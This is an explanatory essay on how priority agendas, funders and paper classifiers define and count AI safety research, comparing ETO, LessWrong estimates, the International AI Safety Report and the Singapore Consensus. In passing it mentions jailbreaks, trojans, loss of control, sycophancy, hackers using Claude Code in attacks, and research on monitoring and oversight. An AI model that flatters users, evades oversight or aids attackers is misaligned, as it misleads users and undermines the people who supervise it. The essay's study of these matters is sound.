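# How public priority frameworks, funders and classifiers define AI safety research

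## What a definition of AI safety research has to decide

AI safety research is, roughly, the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Governments, charitable foundations, expert panels and groups that count scientific papers define its scope differently, to suit their own work. The definition used affects which projects get money, whom governments consult as experts, and how large a safety effort an AI company can claim to make.

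Published estimates of how much AI research is about safety can differ widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a deliberately broad definition to build a classifier, a model that labels each paper as safety research or not. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were safety research. A group writing on the online forum LessWrong used a narrower definition, centred on the most advanced models and on systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Their *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety papers made up 8.3% of those accepted in 2026 at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML.

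The narrower definition gave the larger figure because the two groups counted safety papers against different pools of research. ETO's pool includes AI articles from every discipline, provided they have an English title or abstract. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that roughly a tenth of English-language AI research has a medical application. A paper that uses AI to read scans enlarges the pool but usually doesn't count as safety research. The LessWrong group's pool includes only papers that passed review at conferences where people who build AI models publish. The figures also cover different years. In the LessWrong group's conference series, the share for 2022 was 1.0%, about half of ETO's estimate. So neither figure corrects the other, and together they cannot show that safety research quadrupled.

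### Systems, harms and kinds of work

Anyone who defines AI safety research has to decide which AI systems it covers, which harms matter, which kinds of work qualify, and what test an individual project must pass.

ETO starts from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Credit-scoring programs and the software of driverless cars both qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, focuses primarily on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. It explicitly excludes self-driving cars. A study of how a car's vision system copes with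 fog, which might prevent road deaths, is therefore safety research under ETO's definition but outside the scope of the Singapore Consensus.

Deciding which harms to include is harder. A harm-inclusive definition covers all the harm that AI systems do, including biased decisions, loss of privacy and products that fail. A catastrophic-risk-focused definition covers only severe, large-scale harm, such as people losing control of an AI system or a terrorist using one to make a weapon that kills thousands. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the inclusive definition, but give evidence that many researchers and organisations use the catastrophic one in practice, even where their stated definitions sound broad.

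Many definitions fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which world leaders commissioned at a 2023 summit to assess the scientific evidence, covers cyberattacks and loss of control, but also unreliable systems and effects on jobs. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition addressed.

Including AI ethics in the definition can greatly increase the number of papers counted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics by vocabulary, using hand-made lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. It found 2,874 papers with only safety words, 2,959 with only ethics words and 609 with both. Counting every paper that uses safety vocabulary gives 3,483, and adding the ethics papers nearly doubles that to 6,442.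 These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because keywords are a crude guide to what a paper is about and "safety" vocabulary covers much more than catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten venues, avoids the choice by measuring safety-focused and ethics-focused shares separately, so readers can combine them if they wish.

A definition also has to decide which kinds of work count. Casper and Mindermann include only technical research and exclude AI policy. ETO also leaves out most policy papers, reasoning that such research generally tries to shape other people's incentives to build safer AI and does not deal directly with how to build it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include proposals for governing AI, and also philosophical work on whether a very capable machine would tend to seek power, as long as the aim is to reduce harm. This decision sometimes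 makes little difference because of which papers are searched. The LessWrong group has a category for policy and governance, but only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers it found since 2019 belong there, presumably because machine-learning conferences publish little policy research.

### Three tests for a single project

Under a topic criterion, a project is safety research if its subject is on a list. ETO's list includes explainability, the study of how to make an AI system's decisions understandable to people, so a paper on explaining why a model rejected a loan application counts. The criterion is convenient for sorting thousands of papers because nobody has to guess the researchers' intent. But it groups together projects with different purposes, such as studying a model's inner workings to make it run faster and studying them to look for signs of deception.

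An intent criterion classifies research by its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on filtering bomb-making instructions out of a model's training data qualifies, whatever technique it uses. But a project's aim is hard to check. In criticising the catastrophic view, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents its contribution in terms of future systems. Their own test faces the same difficulty when an assessor has only the written paper to go on. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) add in *Safetywashing* that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety in order to appeal to grantmakers, and that people tend to accept whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety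 research by default.

Under the differential-impact criterion, a project counts as AI safety research if its results improve safety more than they improve general capability. This distinguishes safety research from capabilities research, whose main result is a more able or more efficient AI system. In a study relevant to this criterion, Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark followed that score.

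Two of their results show how differently safety benchmarks can behave:

- On MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure how well a model matches human preferences, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. A developer could raise its score there just by building a stronger model.
- On resistance to jailbreaks that people had written (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse), the correlation was −31.4%. Stronger models were, if anything, somewhat easier to trick.

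A better jailbreak score is therefore stronger evidence of safety work than a better MT-Bench score. However, the method can't be used where no good benchmark exists. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, the detection of anomalous inputs, or trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), because those areas lacked well-established tests. Their correlations also describe benchmarks, so judging a particular project takes a further step. The correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training methods change.

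Definitions often mix these tests. ETO classifies papers mainly by subject matter, but its rules make a paper less likely to qualify if it leans on performance gains against benchmarks, which roughly approximates a differential-impact test. Casper and Mindermann describe their field as research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which is also a differential-impact idea but includes no way to measure that impact. Even if each definition uses only one of the three tests, two options each for systems, harms and kinds of work give 24 possible definitions.

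### The safety share

A count means little without something to compare it with, so most discussions turn on a fraction:

safety share = safety effort ÷ total research effort

Safety research's share of total effort can be measured in papers, people, money or compute (the computing power that researchers use). The definition of safety research determines what counts toward that share. What belongs in the total is a separate decision, which tends to get less attention.

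To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, 1,000 of them at leading conferences, and some of these papers count as safety research under a broad definition and some under a narrow one.

| Definition and pool (invented figures) | Safety papers | All papers in the pool | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, every AI paper | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
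| Narrow definition, every AI paper | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Broad definition, leading conferences | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Narrow definition, leading conferences | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |

Within either pool, the narrow definition gives the lower share. But the narrow definition counts 80 papers at conferences, and their share is four times that of the 200 papers the broad definition counts across everything, even though nobody in this example disagrees about the facts.

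Safety's share of AI research depends on the size of the whole field as well as the number of safety papers. If 200 safety papers out of 10,000 AI papers become 800 out of 40,000, the share is still 2%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports a similar pattern. Safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. The share can also rise without new safety work. If the 200 safety papers stay and the pool shrinks to 5,000, the share doubles to 4%.

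The choice of unit matters just as much within a company. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and the 100 who work on safety use 2% of its research computing power. Its safety share is then 10% measured in people and 2% measured in compute. Both figures are correct, but the company would probably publicize the 10%. If it also counts its product engineers as research staff, the share measured in people falls below 10%.

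### What a definition is for

People define AI safety research for at least four purposes: to summarise evidence, set priorities, award grants and count the research. A definition that works well for one purpose can work badly for another.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, summarises evidence for policymakers, so it can sensibly drop a subject that somebody else covers. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Narrowing the scope for this reason would make it unreliable for counting research. A company that followed the report's scope would have included its research on bias in its 2025 total and left it out in 2026, even though its staff were still doing the same work.

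Casper and Mindermann want to direct money and attention to open problems, so they have to update their list as events unfold. In 2026 they made societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for and respond to AI failures and misuse, a main area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Such updates are good practice for an agenda, but someone who used successive editions to track growth could record a jump in safety research that came from the change to the list. An agenda may also leave out work that is well funded or nearly finished, which a complete total has to include.

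A funder usually announces what it will consider in a request for proposals, a public call for applications. The wording can be fairly loose because staff read each application and can question the applicant, which also lets an intent criterion work tolerably well. A funder can also turn down good safety research because other funders already pay for it. A project's absence from a call is therefore weak evidence that it is not safety research.

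Counting safety research requires rules that different people will apply in the same way to a very large number of papers. ETO had staff label articles using its draft definition and revised the wording over several rounds before training a classifier on the results. It deliberately made the definition broad to fit a range of views about what safety means, and it tells users to treat its counts as estimates. The drawback is that a trivial article counts as much as an important one, and some exclusions would seem odd in other contexts. For example, research agendas ordinarily do not count, so the Singapore Consensus, which exists to direct safety research, would fall outside the definition.

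Unlike ETO, an AI developer that reports its own safety share benefits from a higher result. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the reasons companies present capability gains as safety progress, and they expect more of this when public pressure or regulatory scrutiny is strong. A loose phrase in ETO's rules makes its estimate less precise, but the same phrase in a company's accounts would also give managers room to choose the number.

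## The International AI Safety Report and its wide list of risks

The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, which produced an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. A company that wanted to base its accounts on an official list of AI risks might well start with this report.

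The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that these experts include an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member. The panel gives technical feedback, while the writers keep full control of the content. A US Department of Commerce official sat on the panel for the 2025 edition, but the United States isn't listed among the nominating countries for the 2026 edition.

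Neither edition recommends specific policies. The report describes the evidence and, where it is thin, lists gaps for future research to fill. Bengio also avoids recommending policies as chair. But in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, speaking only as a researcher, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI.

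### What each edition covers

The 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI. Besides chatbots, Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to many tasks. They exclude programs that only play chess or rank search results. Within general-purpose AI, they concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They argue that policymakers face the hardest choices where the science is least settled, because acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed.

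They sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of capable AI across society, and they can arise even when every system works as intended. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) used the same three groups for a longer list.

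| Group | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; bias; loss of control | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
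| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The list shrank from thirteen risks to eight. Bias, environment, privacy, copyright, the research divide and market concentration no longer have their own sections. A new section on human autonomy concerns people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs. It covers people who trust a system's answers without checking them, and users who grow lonelier as they rely on AI companions.

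Some of the older material moved to other parts of the report. Dependence on a few models, where one fault can spread to hospitals and banks at once, now appears as an obstacle to managing risk. Privacy comes up as a drawback of certain safeguards, such as logging everything a model produces so that investigators can identify AI-generated content later. Market concentration no longer has its own section, but Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power gets less attention than it deserves.

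Between the two editions, the team published two shorter updates, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The First Key Update, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the Second Key Update, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The last chapter of the 2026 edition is also about risk management. It describes organisational practices such as testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It also describes technical safeguards, including removing harmful material from training data, training models to resist jailbreaks, filtering what users send and receive, and marking AI-generated images so that software can recognise them. Other topics are societal resilience and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

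The technical safeguards come closest to a list of safety research topics, but the same chapter also covers measures such as acceptable-use policies, which a company can adopt without doing any research.

### How the report defines safety

The 2026 edition's long glossary has no entry for "AI safety" or "safety research". According to the nearest entry, an AI system is safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". A separate entry defines security as a system's resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code.

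This definition covers the first two groups of risks but not the third. For example, a translation system that never makes a mistake and that nobody can misuse counts as safe under it, even if the system puts thousands of translators out of work.

The International AI Safety Report treats resilience work, such as strengthening a power grid against attack, as part of managing AI risk, although most of this work leaves the AI system unchanged. It would therefore be excluded if the entry were turned into a definition of research as work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Bengio and colleagues don't propose such a definition.

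### Why a list of risks does not settle which research counts

A list of risks includes the harms that worry people but doesn't specify which work on those harms is safety research. People work on the same harm for very different reasons.

The International AI Safety Report lists unreliable systems as a risk, including AI that writes faulty code, so almost any improvement to a coding model reduces a listed risk. If that were enough to qualify as safety research, a developer could count much of its ordinary product work.

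As an example of public support for resilience, Bengio and colleagues cite TRACTOR, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to translate software from the programming language C into Rust, which would remove a common type of security flaw. The project may well make AI-assisted cyberattacks harder, but it would be worth doing even if no attacker had ever used AI.

The list also includes risks that may not be serious. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered some kinds of malicious use despite evidence that they might not be serious risks at present, in order to give a comprehensive overview. The 2026 edition similarly warns that the risks it includes aren't necessarily likely, severe or in need of government action. This breadth is sensible in a survey of evidence, but it means that a study of a listed risk might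 find there was little to prevent.

### The case of jobs

The list includes risks that are still uncertain, such as harm to the labour market. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, involve tasks that general-purpose AI could do or help with. Studies published before December 2025 give mixed evidence of actual harm. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

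Consider four imaginary projects on this subject:

- An economist measures how demand for freelance writers changes after a new model comes out.
- A city runs a trial to see whether retraining helps translators who have lost their jobs.
- A developer redesigns its coding assistant so that junior programmers learn from it and stay employable.
- A consultancy measures how many hours a call centre saves by using a chatbot.

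All four projects concern a risk that the report lists. Bengio and colleagues use productivity studies like the consultancy's to assess how AI may affect jobs, so its study could also supply evidence for the chapter. A topic criterion based on the report's list would count all four as AI safety research. The glossary's definition of safety would probably exclude them all, since the job losses come from systems that work properly and that nobody is misusing. An intent criterion would count the retraining trial and the redesigned assistant if their purpose was to reduce harm from AI. It might count the economist's study, depending on why she did it, and would probably exclude the consultancy's.

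It is much harder to say what counts as preventing harm for jobs than for weapons because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the harm and the benefit often come from the same use of AI. If a chatbot lets ten people do the work of fifteen, the same efficiency that saves the employer money threatens the other five jobs.

In their list of recent funding for societal resilience, Bengio and colleagues include $10 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. A company could cite this passage to count its economics grants as safety spending, while a competitor could cite the report's glossary to exclude similar grants. Both would be quoting the report accurately, but their totals would not be comparable.

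### Is there enough safety research?

Bengio and colleagues give an economic reason to expect companies to do too little safety research. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as a woman whose face appears in fake pornography. Because the developer doesn't suffer that harm, it may have too little reason to pay for research that would reduce it. Companies that delay a release for more testing also risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. This argument doesn't measure how much safety research companies do or how much would be enough.

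Bengio and colleagues conclude that known investment in resilience is small compared with overall AI investment. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience. OpenAI itself committed $50 million to initiatives including public understanding of AI, Anthropic gave $10 million, and the UK AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total. For overall investment, Bengio and colleagues cite $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres and other infrastructure over four years.

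That conclusion depends heavily on the foundation's pledge, which equals nearly three-quarters of the $33.9 billion. The other sums together come to about 0.2%. The pledge is a commitment rather than spending, and it also covers other causes, so the total doesn't show how much will go to resilience. Some of the smaller sums pay for things like AI literacy, which is useful but isn't research. The comparison shows that several known commitments are small, but it doesn't measure safety's share of funding across the field.

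The report has firmer evidence on who can do the research. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Few outside researchers can afford to reproduce a company's training decisions and check their effects on safety. Developers also have more capable models than those they release, so research that needs these models has to happen largely inside the companies or with their permission.

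Bengio told Transformer that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and gave the example of hackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in attacks in late 2025. He was comparing results rather than effort, and safety could fall behind even with a large share of the money if protecting a model is harder than improving it.

### For and against so wide a list

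The best argument for covering many risks is that the report has to be useful to many governments with different concerns. These governments nominate the report's advisers but don't approve its text. Their officials are more likely to rely on an assessment that covers what worries them. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion and calls for fair access to computing power and data. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, writes about security, opportunity and growth. A report only on weapons and loss of control would be less useful to a government mainly concerned about employment. Bengio and colleagues hope to give countries shared evidence that each can act on according to its own values.

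The original mandate also gives some support to a broad list of risks. The declaration governments issued at Bletchley stressed dangers at the frontier, including misuse and loss of control, but it also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The 2026 edition leaves most of those broader effects to other assessments. Experts from 29 countries still advised on it, so international backing doesn't seem to require the full 2025 list.

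The objection is that even a list of eight risks is too broad to separate safety research from the study of AI's effects in general. Bengio and colleagues call for better statistics on blackmail with fake images and for long-term studies of people who use AI companions. Criminologists and psychologists could do this valuable work without examining how a model behaves or how to change it. If all such work counted as safety research, a developer could report a large safety effort while doing little to keep its own models under control.

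This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the report to decide what counts as safety research, though Bengio and colleagues never offered it for that purpose. Counting only work on malicious use and malfunctions would match the glossary and exclude work on jobs and AI companions. It would still include surveys of fraud victims, and routine improvements to coding models would still count as work on reliability. The Singapore Consensus, which builds on the report, lists research priorities instead of harms.

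## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists technical problems that researchers from competing companies and countries agree are worth working on. It came out of two meetings that Singapore's government organised, in April 2025 and May 2026. For a developer deciding which of its projects count as safety research, the Consensus is easier to use than the International AI Safety Report, which is the source for most of the Consensus's account of the risks.

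### How the two editions came about

A committee of eight academics from North America, China and Singapore prepared a consultation draft for the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper et al., 2025). The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it. They commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes.

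The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, university researchers and people from non-profit groups. They all contributed as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

Casper and Mindermann updated the 2025 text for the second edition. More than 100 people from 13 countries discussed it on 18 and 19 May 2026, and there were again several rounds of comments. The eight academics stayed on the steering committee and six people joined them, including one from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that helped run the meeting, and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed, whereas the Chinese contributors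 in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes.

The new edition came out in July 2026 with a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The companion report gives ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. Much of it describes how companies already run agents, so it is closer to a guide to good practice than a research agenda.

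### The scope rule

Both editions cover only technical AI safety research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", exclude policy research, and focus "primarily" on general-purpose AI. Only the 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The word "merely" is hard to interpret here. Read literally, it excludes only research that makes AI more powerful and does nothing else, so a project that makes a model both more capable and more trustworthy would qualify. But "focused on" suggests that trustworthiness has to be the main purpose, with any gain in capability a side effect. The Singapore Consensus doesn't specify which reading is intended or how to judge a mixed project.

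The priorities themselves include many mixed projects. Casper and Mindermann include research on stopping models from making false statements, which can harm users and damage education. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is also a better product, so a developer with no interest in safety would still want one. Casper and Mindermann also want better tests of whether AI agents are reliable in real use, and describe progress on agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

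Neither edition defines "trustworthy". Both have a glossary that defines alignment and control, but not safety or trustworthiness. Tegmark and colleagues come closest in their introduction, which explains "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Like the International AI Safety Report's entry on unreliable systems, this would count much ordinary product work as safety research. They are open about the limits of their terms and do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's. That is reasonable in a document that 100 researchers have to accept, but it gives someone tallying safety research little to apply.

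The 2026 edition's section on controlling very capable systems also contains a much stricter test. The section covers scalable oversight, meaning techniques that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system, for example by having two strong systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Casper and Mindermann point out that developers could use the same techniques to build models too capable for people to monitor reliably. They warn against "safetywashing", a term Ren and colleagues also use, which they describe as citing safety to justify work that "does not provide net value for safety".

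Suppose a developer spends $10 million training models through debate. The method makes the models slightly easier to supervise and much better at reasoning in general.

- If the rule excludes only work that does nothing for safety, the full $10 million counts.
- If trustworthiness has to be the main purpose, the answer depends on why the company ran the project, which outsiders can't easily check.
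- If the project has to have net value for safety, it may not count at all, since the extra capability could outweigh the better supervision.

Casper and Mindermann offer the net-value idea as a caution about one kind of research. They don't include it in the scope rule or explain how to measure it, and they keep scalable oversight on their list.

The boundary around general-purpose AI is also unclear in places. The International AI Safety Report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, as general-purpose AI. Casper and Mindermann use the same definition but cite an earlier version of AlphaFold as an example of a system that lacks generality. The versions differ, but a laboratory studying how to prevent misuse of such models couldn't be sure whether its work was in scope.

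### From three areas to four

Tegmark and colleagues sorted AI safety research into three areas that follow the life of an AI system: assessing its risks, building it, and controlling it after release. Casper and Mindermann kept these areas and added societal resilience.

| Area | Examples from 2025 | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Studies of how much a model helps would-be attackers; more precise measurement of risk; secure access for outside auditors | Studies of how much a model helps would-be attackers; tests that a model can't recognise as tests; secure access for outside auditors |
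| Development | Training models to resist jailbreaks; examining their inner workings; testing safety methods on deliberately flawed models | Filtering training data; safer open-weight models; agents that cooperate safely with other agents |
| Control | Off-switches; monitoring users for misuse; tracing AI-generated content; resilience research | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; scalable oversight; using AI systems that can't act as checks on those that can |
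| Societal resilience | Part of control | AI tools for cyber defence; screening of DNA orders; identity systems for AI agents |

The areas overlap. For example, Tegmark and colleagues note that a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to either of two areas, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the AI system. The overlap doesn't affect a company's total as long as the company counts the filter once, but it would make comparisons between areas unreliable.

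Comparing the two editions is harder still because some topics moved. The 2025 edition classed methods for tracing AI-generated content and tracking how models spread as control research. Casper and Mindermann put them under societal resilience, so a company that followed the headings would report a rise in resilience work and a fall in control work without changing any projects.

Other topics lost their own sections, including the use of deliberately flawed models to test safety methods, even though Tegmark and colleagues had cited a survey that found too little research of this kind. Such a project could still count as a way of checking that a system works as it should, but someone using the section headings as a checklist might leave it out.

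### Societal resilience

Some resilience research still concerns AI systems directly, such as work on marking AI-generated images. Identity systems for agents could let investigators trace an agent's actions to the person or company responsible.

Other priorities have less to do with any particular AI system. Casper and Mindermann want better screening of commercial DNA orders, so that suppliers notice when a customer asks for part of a dangerous virus. This would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot to plan it. It would not make any model more trustworthy, though the scope rule seems to require that.

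The case for including such work is strongest for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after release and users can remove their safeguards. By common benchmarks, Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. In one experiment they cite, filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied later did. But the best techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. If anyone can eventually obtain a capable model without safeguards, some protection has to come from outside the model.

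Cyber defence shows the problem with counting such work as safety research. Casper and Mindermann report that new models increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They want AI tools that help defenders find and patch these flaws before attackers use them. Such tools could prevent a great deal of harm, but banks and governments would also pay for them, and a model that finds flaws well can also help attackers. A developer could cite the fourth area to count all its work on a security product as safety research.

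Some items fit poorly with other parts of the scope rule. Teaching the public to recognise AI-generated scams is hardly technical research. Casper and Mindermann also include the design of new institutions for a world with many AI agents, such as revised market rules and ways to settle disputes between agents. Much of this institutional design looks like the policy research their rule excludes.

The boundary of AI safety research had already begun to move in 2025, when Tegmark and colleagues included research on how institutions and norms could adapt to AI and on ways to respond to accidents. The second edition made this work more prominent and gave more examples, but kept the wording about trustworthy AI almost unchanged. Counting research by the scope rule alone would therefore give a much smaller total than counting every topic on the list.

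### Priorities by policy area

The 2026 edition also groups its priorities under seven subjects for policymakers: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. The list includes both possible catastrophes and harms already happening to individuals, so the Consensus doesn't use a definition of AI safety focused on catastrophic risk. It also covers studies of AI's effects on privacy and market concentration, which no longer have their own sections in the International AI Safety Report.

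On child safety, the Singapore Consensus calls for shared filters that remove sexual abuse material from training data, and for ways to stop models from producing fake nude images. It cites an estimate that the number of realistic AI-generated videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. It considers the science fairly mature and says the main obstacles are agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them and making safeguards hard to remove. That makes it difficult to say what counts as research. Developing a better filter clearly does, but installing an existing one may prevent more abuse without discovering anything new.

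The mental health priorities raise a similar question because they combine research with good management. The research includes trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health, which would start small and expand gradually, as trials of new medicines do. Casper and Mindermann also want ways to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users even when their beliefs are harmful. The management measures include clear procedures for staff to report concerns within a company.

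Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. A company's safety share could therefore rise while its products remained dangerous, if it kept paying for new safeguards but didn't install the ones it had. It may be better to report installation separately than to count it as research.

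### Areas of mutual interest

Throughout both editions, the writers mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest". These are subjects on which competitors can share research and information at little cost to themselves. The writers compare them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information, because a crash can damage confidence in flying generally. Their examples for AI include:

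- agreed risk thresholds, which specify what level of danger should trigger action;
- shared filters for training data, since no developer benefits from having instructions for biological weapons in it;
- shared reporting of serious incidents;
- features built into computer chips that let a company or country prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets.

Some safety research is hard to share. Tegmark and colleagues note that a company might want to warn others that a new system could help criminals, yet treat its methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities as sensitive. Some safety work also reveals how a model was trained. The label therefore identifies research suitable for cooperation, and a project without it can still be safety research.

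Low-cost cooperation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fund the research. If every developer can use a shared filter, each has some reason to wait for another to build it. This is one argument for public funding, and IMDA staff present the research as a common benefit. IMDA's page for the second meeting, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, calls for global cooperation to make the best use of limited resources.

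### Keeping pace with capabilities

Casper and Mindermann say that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and call for faster public and private investment so that safety research can keep up. As evidence of the industry's growth, they report that revenue from the most advanced models rose by over 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. The main report gives no corresponding figure for safety research, sets no target or deadline, and doesn't specify how much companies or governments should contribute.

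"Keeping pace" could mean several things. If the world spent $100 billion on capabilities research and $2 billion on safety, and both amounts tripled, safety's share would stay the same but the gap would widen from $98 billion to $294 billion. If the phrase instead means that safety methods should be good enough for the models that exist, spending figures aren't enough to judge by, since better protection for open-weight models might need a new idea more than a larger budget.

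Casper and Mindermann come closest to a way of measuring progress when they discuss developers' use of AI to automate their own research. They say that even basic measures of this automation still need to be developed, such as how companies divide research effort between people and AI, and whether automated safety progress is keeping up with automated capabilities progress. These measures would help in calculating a safety share, particularly once AI systems do much of the work and a count of human researchers is a poor guide to it. But anyone using them would first have to decide which automated work was safety research, and the word "merely" would cause the same trouble there.

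### What the agreement shows

The contributors' agreement is useful evidence that the listed topics are worth studying, because some of them work for competing companies and others for governments that distrust one another. The list also includes some topics that could be inconvenient for their employers, such as better access for outside auditors and ways for authorities to learn how companies use their most capable models internally.

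The Singapore Consensus is weaker evidence about which topics should come first. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank the priorities. They describe rounds of comments but don't report a vote, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone strongly supported a topic or just no one firmly opposed it. The list may also be long partly because it is easier to reach agreement by adding a colleague's favourite topic than by removing it.

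The agreement also doesn't mean that work missing from the list falls outside safety research. The organisers invited the participants, and people who doubted the value of technical safety research were probably less likely to attend. In its summary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI says that the 2025 document aimed to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas. An open poll of AI researchers might have found less agreement. Many contributors also work in the field that they recommend funding. They know the subject best and may be right, but their call for more money may not be disinterested.

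Casper and Mindermann mention other limits. Contributors wrote the document in English and came from only some parts of the world. The discussion also left out most of the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI, though AI may still affect their jobs or safety.

There seems to be little published criticism of either edition, and most of the commentary comes from people involved in the project. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, for example, IMDA staff praise the Consensus as a shared research plan and a common language for governments. They also say that Southeast Asian countries need to agree on governance issues it doesn't cover, and that early-stage research should take the region's needs into account. There may be little strong criticism because the priorities are currently voluntary, so few people have a reason to dispute their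 wording. Companies would probably examine the document much more closely if a regulator used it to calculate their safety shares.

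## What philanthropic calls for safety research will pay for

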